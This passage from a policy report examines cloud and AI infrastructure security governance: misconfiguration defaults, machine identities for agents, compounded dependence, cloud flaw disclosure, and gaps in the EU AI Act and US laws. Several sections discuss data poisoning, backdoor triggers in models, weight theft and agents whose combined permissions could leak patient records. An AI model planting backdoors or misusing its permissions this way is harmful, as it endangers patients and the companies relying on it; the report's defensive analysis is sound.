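Google Cloud's general guide states that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. Under the shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for settings, so the claim places most failures on their side. The evidence is thin because the guide refers to a Cloud Security Alliance report that lists misconfiguration as the third of eleven threats, but that ranking does not show what share of breaches it causes. The claim may still be right, since many known incidents began with an exposed key or an open service.

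However, providers choose the default settings. Tenable compares cloud services to a Jenga tower, in which the provider builds each service on top of another. A managed notebook may run on a container service, which runs on a virtual machine, and a risky default in the virtual machine can carry over to the notebook without appearing in the notebook's own settings. The 91 and 77 percent figures both concern provider defaults that customers accepted, so it is hard to call these purely customer mistakes.

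Google largely accepts this argument. Its guide says the shared responsibility model "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security, and that customers need secure settings from the start. Under its alternative, which it calls "shared fate", Google offers tested, ready-made configurations and has worked with two insurers on cover for cloud customers. But customers still have to find and choose a secure configuration, whereas a default applies even if they do nothing.

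Providers have reasons for permissive defaults. Researchers use root access to install libraries, and a stricter setting would interrupt their work. A provider also can't tell which of a hospital's buckets contain patient letters. But when few customers need a risky setting and most leave it unchanged, changing the default is much more practical than expecting thousands of customers to discover the setting themselves. Existing customers are harder to protect this way, because a sudden change could break systems that depend on the old setting.

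### Accounts that programs and agents use

Machine identities are the accounts, keys and tokens that let programs and AI agents use other systems. The hospital company's name-stripping program and its training job each have one. Responsibility is hardest to divide for these identities because the provider often creates the account, the customer sets its permissions, and a program uses it with nobody watching.

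*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and elsewhere cites a ratio as high as 144 to 1. It argues that most organisations don't know what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. The problem is real, but some of the paper's evidence doesn't illustrate it well. The paper blames the 2024 CrowdStrike outage on an ungoverned automated agent, although a faulty software update caused it and better control of accounts might not have prevented it.

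At a ratio of 80 to 1, a hospital company with 2,000 staff would have 160,000 machine identities. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 13,000 hours, or nearly eight years of one person's work. The company would have to automate most of the review, but checking whether an account's permissions make sense is harder to automate than checking whether the account is unused.

Sources disagree about what a risk figure from Tenable's 2026 report measures. IT Brief New Zealand gives the figure as 52 percent for non-human identities, compared with 37 percent for human ones. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* describes the 52 percent as the share of non-human identities with critical excessive permissions, but a Tenable manager quoted by Information Security Buzz describes it as the share of organisations that have any such identities. Under the manager's definition, 52 percent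 would be unsurprising, because an organisation would count if it had one such account among thousands.

Agents add a further difficulty because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the hospital company lets an agent read patient records to draft letters, and later lets it send email to arrange appointments. The agent can then send a patient's record to a stranger. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that existing access systems were not designed to judge such combinations while an agent is working. An agent may also pass its credentials and part of its task to another agent, which makes it harder to establish afterwards who authorised an action.

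CoSAI generally makes the customer accountable for identity and access management, while the cloud provider supplies the tools. But accountability for an agent's behaviour depends on how independently the agent works. If a person starts every action, the user or organisation is accountable. If a person only approves or supervises the agent's plans, the application developer is accountable, and for the most independent agents the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform. This is sensible in principle, but the same agent may need approval for one task and act alone on the next. The cloud's access log might show only that the same account made both requests, so the companies would also need to record the agent's level of independence.

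Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend giving a program access only for a particular task and withdrawing it automatically afterwards. A key stolen from the hospital company's training job would then stop working when the run ended. The neocloud and the hyperscaler would both have to support short-lived keys, and the company would have to rewrite older programs that rely on permanent ones.

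## What studies of cloud governance have found

Most studies of cloud governance are policy papers. They draw on public documents and conversations with specialists to argue what governments should do, but they seldom measure how often things go wrong. They are most useful for explaining why customers and regulators can't easily close the gaps that contracts leave.

### Competing aims

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a broad survey before large language models were in wide use. The survey, *Cloud Governance Challenges* (Levite and Kalwani, 2020), sorts the issues into five groups: security and robustness, resilience, consumer protection, prosperity and sustainability (including jobs and the environment), and human and civil rights. It adds that people approach these issues from four perspectives, focusing on individual providers, the industry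 as a whole, the customers who depend on it, or governments' own use of the cloud.

People who look from only one of these perspectives can miss problems that another would reveal. If one well-run provider serves every hospital in a region, an inspector who examines only the provider's practices may find nothing wrong, but an official in charge of the region's emergency care should still worry about all the hospitals losing service together. Levite and Kalwani similarly argue that market concentration makes cloud services cheaper and more efficient but can weaken consumer protection and worsen some security problems.

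Regulators also have to decide what to regulate. Many countries already treat banks, power companies and telephone networks as critical infrastructure, and these businesses increasingly depend on the cloud. A government could extend the label to cloud computing, but would then have to decide whether it covers the whole sector, a provider, a service, a function or a single data centre. American lawmakers asked a federal council to regulate cloud providers as systemically important financial utilities. Levite and Kalwani point out that everything already in that category was a clearing house or an exchange, whereas cloud providers are not mainly financial businesses.

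Some rules also work against their stated purpose. A law that gives government agencies access to cloud systems may make those systems easier to attack. Governments often defend requirements to keep data in the country as security measures, but Levite and Kalwani think the real aim is to help domestic industry.

By design, the survey covers only public clouds, which anyone can rent, and does not rank the issues or recommend policies. Microsoft supported Carnegie's cloud governance project. The survey discusses rules that a large provider might dislike, but a sponsor would have little to object to because the survey sets no priorities. Carnegie's later Cloud Reassurance work, in 2023 and 2024, focused on systemic risk, the danger that one provider's failure spreads through the economy.

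### Compounded dependence

In *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, Zuo, Sherman and colleagues (2023) give a more specific account of systemic risk. They examined healthcare, transport, energy, defence and finance, mostly using public information, along with background conversations and three workshops with anonymous participants. They asked how much data each sector kept in the cloud, whether it needed the cloud's ability to expand quickly, and whether it could keep working without the cloud. The Atlantic Council published the report under a policy that donors do not determine its conclusions, but the notice stating this policy does not name the donors.

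The report names two features of cloud risk. One is compounded dependence, in which a huge range of organisations come to rely on a few shared systems, including obscure ones that customers never chose and may not know about. This happens because providers keep costs down by reusing systems. A provider with hundreds of thousands of customers builds one login service or scheduling program and uses it for all of them, as well as inside its own other products.

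An Amazon outage on 25 November 2020 shows how this can go wrong without an attacker:

1. Amazon added capacity to Kinesis, a service that collects streams of data for many of its other services.
2. The new capacity overloaded the operating system on Kinesis's front-end servers, and Kinesis failed.
3. Errors and delays spread to services that relied on Kinesis, including Cognito, which handles logins, and CloudWatch, which monitors other systems.
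4. Amazon struggled to tell customers what was happening, because its status page relied on Cognito.

The outage disrupted the websites or services of New York's transit authority, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the *Washington Post*, among others. A customer that used neither Kinesis nor Cognito directly could still have lost service if another product it used depended on them.

Different cloud providers can also depend on the same software and hardware. Zuo and colleagues note that Amazon and IBM both used Xen, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Most providers also bought processors from Intel or AMD. Flaws in those processors, called Meltdown and Spectre, could let one customer read another's data, so several providers had to change their infrastructure at about the same time.

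This weakens the common precaution of keeping a second system in reserve. Suppose the hospital company runs its gateway at two providers, each unavailable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would be down together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if a login service they share causes a tenth of each provider's downtime, both are down together at least 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. One provider alone would be down roughly 88 hours a year, so the second still prevents most of the downtime, but what remains is about ten times what the company expected.

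Cloud customers can be exposed together because they made the same mistake, as well as because they rely on the same component. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, the attacker used a scanner to look for a common error in the settings of Amazon storage and found data from more than thirty organisations. They had all made the same error in setting up the product, and no Amazon service had failed as Kinesis did.

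Zuo and colleagues argue that the variety of companies' own machines limits how far an attack can reach, because an attacker has to study each one separately. They do not claim that the cloud is less safe, and they think companies' own machines are often more vulnerable individually. AI may be eroding the protection that variety provides. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made thousands of attempts with little human effort, and similar agents could presumably study many small networks at once.

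### Delegated control and visibility

The report's other concept is delegated control and visibility. An organisation that moves to the cloud hands over control of the machines, and with it most of its ability to see how they work and how they might fail. With its own data centre, it could in theory trace where its data go and find the weak points. As a cloud customer, it usually has to rely on the terms of its contract. The provider can replace a whole generation of equipment without telling anyone, as long as the service meets the agreed level of availability.

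Zuo and colleagues take their best evidence from a US Treasury report on banks, also from 2023. Some banks did not learn how many of a provider's data centres they relied on until something went wrong. Some contracts did not specify how quickly the provider had to restore service or how it would notify customers of an incident. The banks were large and closely regulated and had specialist staff, so a hospital company would probably do no better.

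Subcontracting reduces visibility further. A software company may store its customers' data with a cloud provider they have never heard of, as Notion's customers discovered after the Fireworks breaches. Investigators may also need the provider's logs, which it cannot simply hand over because they contain other tenants' records.

Providers may keep this information to themselves because they consider the design of their systems a trade secret, want freedom to change it, or fear that openness will lead to regulation and lawsuits. They may also not have the information. When the US government asked for a standard inventory of the components in software, the agency responsible postponed the question of cloud services because a provider would have to track its own code, the infrastructure underneath and any outside services. A disclosure rule can overcome reluctance, but a provider that doesn't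 know its own dependencies has to map them before it can comply.

Compounded dependence and delegated visibility make each other worse. A regulator who wants to reduce compounded dependence has to find the shared components, and delegated visibility makes them hard to see. Counting cloud users doesn't help much. According to the Treasury, more than 90 percent of banks had something in the cloud, but only 24 percent of North American banks had begun moving critical work there.

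Zuo and colleagues therefore recommend setting up a cloud office in each US agency that oversees a critical sector. The office would survey which providers the sector uses, what it uses them for, the contract terms and the fallback options. The researchers also want Congress to choose a body to watch for risks that cross sectors. A survey would be a sensible start, but hospitals can report only the dependencies they know about, so the government would have to ask the providers about hidden ones like Cognito.

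The report predates most of the AI services described here, and it relies largely on outages and well-known flaws rather than a count of failures. Its concepts apply to AI at least as well as to ordinary computing, because fewer companies can supply the chips and a customer may get access to those chips through a neocloud or an inference company. The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit is a clear example of compounded dependence.

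### How much existing practice covers

In his 2025 study, Sherman examines how many of AI's data risks are new. He divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs). He includes APIs and SDKs, which are code that moves data in and out of models, because they are widely used and the security of that data depends on them.

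He wants to stop policy from shifting abruptly from one component to another. Around 2018, many people in Washington thought that the country with the most training data would lead in AI, and some argued against privacy laws for that reason. Attention later moved to protecting model weights, which requires some of the same security rules that those arguments had discouraged.

Sherman then proposes three ways of matching the components to existing controls. The table applies them to the hospital company.

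| Approach | Questions to ask | What the hospital company might do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the data | Are the data stored, moving or in use? | Encrypt stored letters, protect them in transit, and limit the training job's access | Letters that were already false when they arrived |
| Threat actor | Who wants the data, what can they do, where is the company weak, and how bad would the result be? | Keep offline backups if extortion is the main worry | Attackers the company has not thought of |
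| Supplier | Who provides the data, who owns or influences them, and how good is their security? | Ask the letter supplier how it vets writers and checks doses | Public data with no identifiable supplier, or a supplier that answers wrongly |

For stored data, NIST has a control that covers encryption, offline storage and keeping encryption keys in protected hardware. It applies in the same way to discharge letters and payroll records. The approaches can also lead to different priorities. In one of Sherman's examples, a university fears a spying firm that is good at breaking into routers but cannot decrypt large files. The university has too many devices to secure them all, so it encrypts its health data and keeps the files offline whenever it can. Looking only at the state of the data would not have shown why those two measures should come first.

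Existing controls leave the two gaps mentioned in the first section, poisoned training data and backdoors. An attacker can create a backdoor without poisoning data by building it into a model's architecture, the layout that determines how data flow through it. Sherman suggests filtering data better, testing finished models, and asking suppliers what they do about poisoning. The experiments described earlier show that neither filtering nor testing is reliable yet.

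The study is a framework supported by hypothetical examples and discussions with unnamed specialists. Sherman did not test it on real incidents or ask companies to use it. He runs an advisory firm, Global Cyber Strategies, but the framework does not depend on any product.

#### Is AI exceptional?

Sherman warns against "AI exceptionalism", which treats AI as separate from the cloud and telephone systems it runs on and assumes that all its security problems are new. Most of the incidents in this report support his view. LLMjacking and the Fireworks breaches depended mainly on stolen credentials. Hugging Face could have contained much of the damage by isolating the machines that opened strangers' files. The fake Privacy Filter used a familiar form of deception, although the lure was new.

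However, that evidence is biased towards familiar crimes. Companies notice bills, malware and strange logins, but planting a backdoor doesn't add to a company's bill. Existing monitoring is least likely to reveal the two risks that Sherman considers exceptional, so their absence from incident reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

Data poisoning is not completely new. A dishonest clerk with a valid password could always enter a wrong dose in a medical record, and access controls would not have stopped that either. AI makes the error harder to find and remove. A pharmacist can correct a record, but once a model has learned from 300 records with wrong doses, nobody can identify which weights contain the mistake. This suggests that companies should keep ordinary data quality checks and apply them before training, while they can still help.

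Sherman's exclusions are a bigger problem for the framework. He leaves out computing hardware and infrastructure, which Brackett covers in companion papers. He also leaves out AI agents, because their permissions and partial independence would complicate the analysis. That was a reasonable limit for a paper in 2025, but the Hugging Face intruders were agents, and an agent that can both read patient records and send email creates a risk that none of the seven components captures. Anyone using the framework today needs to add a list of what each program may do with the data.

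### Location or verifiable security

In her December 2025 paper, Brackett argues that governments should judge cloud providers by verifiable security measures. Governments often judge them instead by their nationality or the location of their data centres. France's SecNumCloud certificate, for example, restricts foreign ownership and requires providers to keep data locally. Eight countries, including the Netherlands and Poland, opposed attempts to add similar rules to an EU-wide scheme.

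Location is easy to check but has little bearing on most attacks. An exposed key or a flaw in container software is as exploitable in Paris as in Virginia. Brackett also describes a company complying with a location rule on paper. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems, so Microsoft had people with security clearances supervise engineers who lacked them, some of them in China. The supervisors often lacked the technical expertise to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft has reportedly ended the arrangement for the department.

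Location rules also require providers to duplicate equipment and staff, and customers may lose access to useful services. Portugal's data-protection authority fined the national statistics office €4.3 million for using Cloudflare, an American company with a good reputation for network security. Before the Russian invasion, Ukraine suspended its own localisation rules and moved government data abroad so that the data would survive if Russia destroyed Ukraine's data centres. Some of Brackett's evidence on these drawbacks comes from industry groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which have an obvious interest in fewer restrictions. She does not compare breach rates in countries with and without such rules.

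The best reason to care about location is that courts and governments can legally compel a provider within their reach to hand over data, however good its security is. Brackett replies that a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, did not change the need for a warrant to read the content of messages. But the law confirms that American providers may have to produce data they hold abroad, which is what worries many Europeans. A customer can keep the encryption keys away from the provider, but then has to trust whoever manages them.

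Remote verification also has weaknesses. Brackett hopes that attestation will let customers check a machine remotely, but acknowledges that it is not yet cheap or widely available. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys that sign its attestation reports, so customers who rely on attestation still need to consider who controls the building. Brackett's more cautious claim, that governments should not base restrictions exclusively on location, still holds, but location and control of the site should remain part of the assessment for valuable model weights.

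### Flaws that never reach the public record

Verifying a provider's security requires information about its failures. Brackett's March 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, examines how that information becomes public. It draws on a workshop with anonymous participants, so readers cannot tell whether providers were well represented.

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, it normally gets a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In March 2026, it had 1,551 entries, compared with 339,010 in the main US database. Brackett's argument about the cloud has four premises:

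1. Cloud providers need not disclose a flaw in their own service if customers have nothing to do to fix it, and they do not disclose such flaws comprehensively.
2. These flaws therefore often get no CVE identifier. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to issue identifiers for critical flaws, but each provider decides which flaws are critical.
3. CISA's catalogue includes only flaws with identifiers, so the agency cannot use it to warn the public that attackers have exploited one without.
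4. No body compares flaws across providers, so when a researcher finds a weakness in one cloud, nobody systematically checks whether others have it.

If all four hold, public records understate the number of cloud flaws, and some flaws probably remain at one provider after a different provider has fixed them. Two cases described earlier differ in who had to apply the fix. Operators had to install Nvidia's fix for the Container Toolkit, so they needed to know about the flaw. SAP repaired AI Core itself, and the public learned the details from Wiz.

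The fourth premise matters most. Wiz found similar flaws in Microsoft's and Google's separately developed versions of PostgreSQL, a popular database program, and noticing the similarity required looking at both. The third premise matters less than it first appears, because CISA's catalogue mainly helps organisations decide what to repair first, and here customers have nothing to repair. An entry could still prompt them to search their logs for an intruder or replace credentials that the flaw had exposed.

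#### Objections to disclosure

One objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. Brackett herself cites a Google report in which the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 32 days to five. A cloud provider can fix a flaw across its whole service before disclosing it, so attackers can no longer use it there. They might still try the same method on a competitor, which is a good reason to warn other providers privately first. That is easier if an organization is responsible for comparing flaws across providers.

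Disclosure might also make useful warnings harder to find. Submissions of new flaws rose by 32 percent in 2024, and NIST, which maintains the main US database, could not keep up. AI is increasing the number of reports. Mozilla and Anthropic used it to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, while volunteers who maintain free software complain about large numbers of machine-written reports of uneven quality. Requiring cloud providers to publish every minor flaw could make this worse. Providers could instead report minor flaws as totals by type and individually describe only flaws that were serious or that attackers had used.

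Providers may also fear that disclosing more flaws than their competitors will make them look less secure. This problem arises when disclosure is voluntary, and requiring all providers to disclose would reduce it. As for trade secrets, Levite and Kalwani rightly want rules to protect information that is confidential or important for security. But a provider can usually keep the workings of its systems secret while reporting what kind of flaw it had, how long it lasted and whether anyone exploited it.

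Voluntary efforts have not closed the gap in public reporting of cloud flaws. Google paid outside researchers more than $3.5 million in a year for reports of flaws in its cloud, according to the Atlantic Council brief, so there are many flaws to find, but it has no duty to report the findings publicly. A public database backed by Wiz collects known cloud flaws, and an industry group has worked on a common format for security notices, but neither can require providers to take part.

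The case for publishing exploited flaws therefore seems strong, because customers can act on the warning and attackers already know the method, but the case for publishing every flaw is weaker. Nobody can say how many flaws go unpublished under the present system, because providers have not disclosed the evidence that would show it.

#### The weakened American institutions

Three US institutions could supply some of the missing information, but all were in difficulty when the Atlantic Council published the brief.

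| Institution | Purpose | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule under a 2022 law, known as CIRCIA | Make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents | Final rule delayed to May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protect companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats | Lapsed on 30 September 2025, then extended only to September 2026 |
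| Cyber Safety Review Board | Investigate major incidents, such as the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online email service | Dissolved in early 2025 |

CISA had also lost staff and had no confirmed director. Brackett wants Congress to renew the sharing law permanently and to restore the board with enough staff and the power to demand evidence. She also proposes a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, and wants the White House's cyber office to lead efforts to collect data about cloud flaws.

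Restoring the three institutions would not by itself close the gap. The reporting rule covers incidents, but many flaws are found and fixed before anyone exploits them. The sharing law protects companies that choose to share information but does not require them to, and a review board can investigate only a few cases. After the Microsoft break-in, the board recommended more complete disclosure, but providers did not fully adopt the recommendation. Brackett suggests using the reporting rule to add cloud-specific duties, which would probably do more than reviving any of the three in its old form.

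### Providers as a means of regulating AI

The studies above treat cloud providers mainly as a source of risk. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes using them to regulate AI developers. Governments cannot easily watch every developer, but training a very large model takes thousands of chips, which few companies can supply. Under this proposal, cloud providers would secure models and infrastructure, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

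Heim and colleagues argue that providers could do some of this without reading customers' data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can often infer whether the work is large-scale training or inference. Olmo 3's developers used up to 1,024 H100s for about 47 days. If each chip averaged 400 trillion operations a second, which is an assumption, the total was at most:

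1,024 × 47 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a sixtieth of 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report on their models. The paper used this order as its case study, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Customers could also stay below a threshold by splitting their work between providers, so the providers' records would have to be combined. Developers might move to countries without such rules. The paper therefore treats international cooperation as essential.

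This approach uses the imbalance that worries Zuo and colleagues. Customers and regulators see little of what happens inside a provider, but the provider sees much of what its customers do. Better provider records could help investigators trace stolen credentials or distillation campaigns run through disguised accounts. However, an intruder could use the same records to learn which customers were training valuable models and where. Confidential computing protects model weights from a provider's staff, but it does so by hiding work that a verifier might want to inspect.

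Enforcement could also create a new risk from compounded dependence. If a provider wrongly suspended the hospital company's account, the company's wards would lose the model as they would in an outage, so any power to suspend customers should come with notice, a quick appeal and exceptions for essential services. The scheme would otherwise do little for the hospital company, because fine-tuning on 20,000 letters uses a tiny fraction of the computing that such thresholds are meant to catch, and even a perfect count of chip-hours would not reveal the 300 wrong doses.

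## Where general AI governance stops short

AI laws and standards mostly address what a model can do and what people use it for. But data poisoning, weight exposure and pipeline compromise often begin with a storage bucket, a stolen credential or a machine that several companies share. The usual ideas of AI governance still help against these risks, but unevenly.

### What the usual ideas do

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes by use, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" ones. If the hospital company's model only drafts discharge letters, it is probably not high-risk. If the company also intends it to guide the treatment of individual patients, the software may count as a medical device and become high-risk. But the weights, the bucket and the neocloud are the same in both cases, and an intruder could reach them by the same route. The risk class is a reasonable guide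 to how much harm a poisoned model could do, but a poor one to what the weights are worth to a thief or how many other companies rely on the same machines.

Transparency has a similar limit. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. A summary could accurately list a web crawl without revealing that the crawl contained 250 poisoned documents. More detailed records, with sources and hashes, would help a company trace a bad batch after finding it. Publishing more about model weights can do harm, because a list of where the copies are stored would help a thief.

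Human oversight does more against poisoning. Suppose the hospital company's model writes a wrong dose in 200 letters a year, and the clinicians who read the drafts catch 90 percent of them. Twenty wrong letters then reach patients instead of 200, and the clinicians don't need to know what triggers the error. But they see only the model's output, so they can't detect attacks that leave it unchanged. Someone can copy the weights without affecting the letters, and a compromised gateway can deliver correct letters while it collects keys.

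Developers also test models before release. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for evaluations of the most powerful models, particularly before they are first placed on the market. Such a test can miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger. With 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, a tester who tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the right one. The result also applies only to the file tested. An intruder could replace the weights afterwards, so the company needs a signed hash to link the test report to the weights that were tested. A test just before release also doesn't protect the checkpoints, which a thief could have taken weeks earlier.

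Holding someone accountable for harm requires evidence of what happened. Under the Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The hospital company doesn't control the neocloud's own logs, so it could obey this rule fully and still be unable to find out who copied its model.

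Fairness tests compare a model's errors between groups of people, so they might catch some poisoning by accident. If the altered letters all concern patients over 80, a comparison of dose errors by age could reveal them. The tests would miss errors spread evenly over all patients, and any backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the test data. The Act also requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but a company that checked the letters carefully and still missed the supplier's 300 wrong doses might have complied.

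### The argument for a gap

These limits suggest a more general argument:

1. AI rules regulate a model, or a particular use of one.
2. Data poisoning, weight exposure and pipeline compromise arise in storage, credentials and shared machines, which serve many models and uses at once.
3. AI rules put duties on the companies that develop or use AI, and seldom on the company that runs the infrastructure.
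4. So nobody has a duty under AI rules to deal with part of the risk.

General AI governance largely regulates models rather than the infrastructure that runs them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom that depend on how much computing was used to train a model. All of them regulate the trained model, and none imposes duties for running it. Some writers take a wider view. A classification published by Lawfare, for example, includes cloud platforms in an infrastructure layer of AI governance, but it creates no legal obligations.

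The second premise fits weight exposure and pipeline compromise better than poisoning. The supplier's 300 wrong doses arose in a writer's text, not in storage, so no cloud provider could sensibly be responsible for them. The gap in that case is that the hospital company has the duty but no reliable way to inspect the base model it builds on.

The third premise depends on the word "seldom", which readers can check against the legal texts. The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem, because a duty on the developer can still apply to the infrastructure through a contract, as with Anthropic's cloud partners. Small customers such as the hospital company have less say over their contracts, so any gap in the law matters more to them.

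### Europe's high-risk rules

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to naming the risks in this report. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, security measures must address "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)", tampering with pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. This list clearly covers a poisoned base model.

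But Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes part of the difficulty to delays in the technical standards that are supposed to tell companies how to comply.

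Standards matter a good deal here because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security without defining it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 55, which covers the most powerful models. A standard could fairly easily require provenance records and access rules. Writing one that requires a company to find backdoors would be much harder, because no known test detects them reliably.

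When the duties begin, most will fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops an AI system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The hospital company could become a provider by adapting a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must then help it, for instance by passing on known limitations and failure modes, which would not include a backdoor that nobody has found. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

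Article 25(4) is the best evidence against the third premise. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used in it. On a broad reading, a neocloud that rents out chips supplies such a service. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply, which might include logs. It does not have to set a level of protection for the model's weights.

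Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from that paragraph, so the maintainers of a free gateway program would not need an agreement with the hospital company. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the paragraph requires the developer of an open-weight model to make a written agreement with every provider that builds the model into a high-risk system, although the developer may not know who downloaded it. The Act does not make clear how that would work. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers of tools and services, but not for suppliers of models.

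### Europe's rules for powerful models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the European Commission is reviewing. Recital 115 says this protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

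The duty also covers infrastructure, so it is broader than the third premise suggests, but it still falls on the model's developer. A developer that rents its machines is responsible for securing data centers it does not run, and has to do so by contract.

Most models are well below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. On the rough assumptions used earlier, the main stage of training for the larger Olmo 3 model took at most 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the threshold. If the hospital company starts from a model of that size, Article 55 imposes no security duty on the developer unless the European Commission designates the model individually. The hospital company has no such duty either, because a company that fine-tunes a model takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on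 those duties if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the 20,000 letters average 1,000 tokens and the hospital company trains on them three times, it uses 60 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of what Olmo 3's developers used in the first stage.

#### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) as a minimum standard that may influence expectations elsewhere. But the chapter is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", not for AI systems built on those models.

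Signatories to the code first choose a "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The measures they need depend on that goal, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. This resembles RAND's approach, except that RAND defined the attackers at each level, while the code leaves much of the choice to the developer. The measures must also cover physical security and insiders, ASIS International notes. Signatories commit to reporting a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days.

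The code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the only concern is a thief gaining dangerous abilities, but the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve, and it does not account for private information in the weights. The code addresses poisoning less than theft. ALLAI lists filtering and cleaning training data among the code's safety measures, which developers adopt when they judge a model's risks unacceptable.

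#### The Commission's questions

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, outside evaluations, monitoring after release, and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other concerned copyright and training data.

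Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received them. It puts the total at more than 30 companies, but Mondaq attributes that figure to the copyright requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security. The requests gather evidence and do not mean that anyone has broken the law. If the Commission did find inadequate security, it could fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

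The requests may produce the best evidence so far on how developers protect weights, because a company can be fined for a misleading answer. But companies receive them in their role as model developers. Microsoft and Google develop models as well as providing cloud services, but a neocloud that trains no models of its own is outside this part of the law, even if it holds several developers' weights.

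### American laws and guidance

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that covers how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Modification" includes an intruder altering the weights to plant a backdoor. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has met this duty.

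SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer whose weights are copied has nothing to report under that heading unless someone is hurt. Anthropic's proposal to make the copying itself reportable seems clearly better, because a warning is most useful before the harm.

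New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's law gives a cloud provider a security duty just because it stores someone else's weights.

Guidance from the standards institute NIST covers more of these risks but is voluntary. Its *Generative AI Profile* of 2024 discusses data poisoning and the risks of components from other companies. A draft profile from December 2025 applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including the protection of models and training data. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular situations, such as using a language model or running an agent.

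The overlays largely avoid the problem in the first premise. A storage control applies to whoever runs the storage, whether it holds model weights or payroll records, and the overlay adds requirements specific to model weights. This is the kind of matching Sherman recommends. But a neocloud has to follow an overlay only if the contract requires it.

### Whether cybersecurity law fills the gap

AI rules don't have to cover what other laws already cover. For example, NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, regulates cloud providers, data-centre operators and healthcare providers. If the hospital company and its neocloud are in the EU and are not very small, NIS2 applies to both, whether or not their machines run AI. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, 72 hours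 for a fuller notice and a month for a final report.

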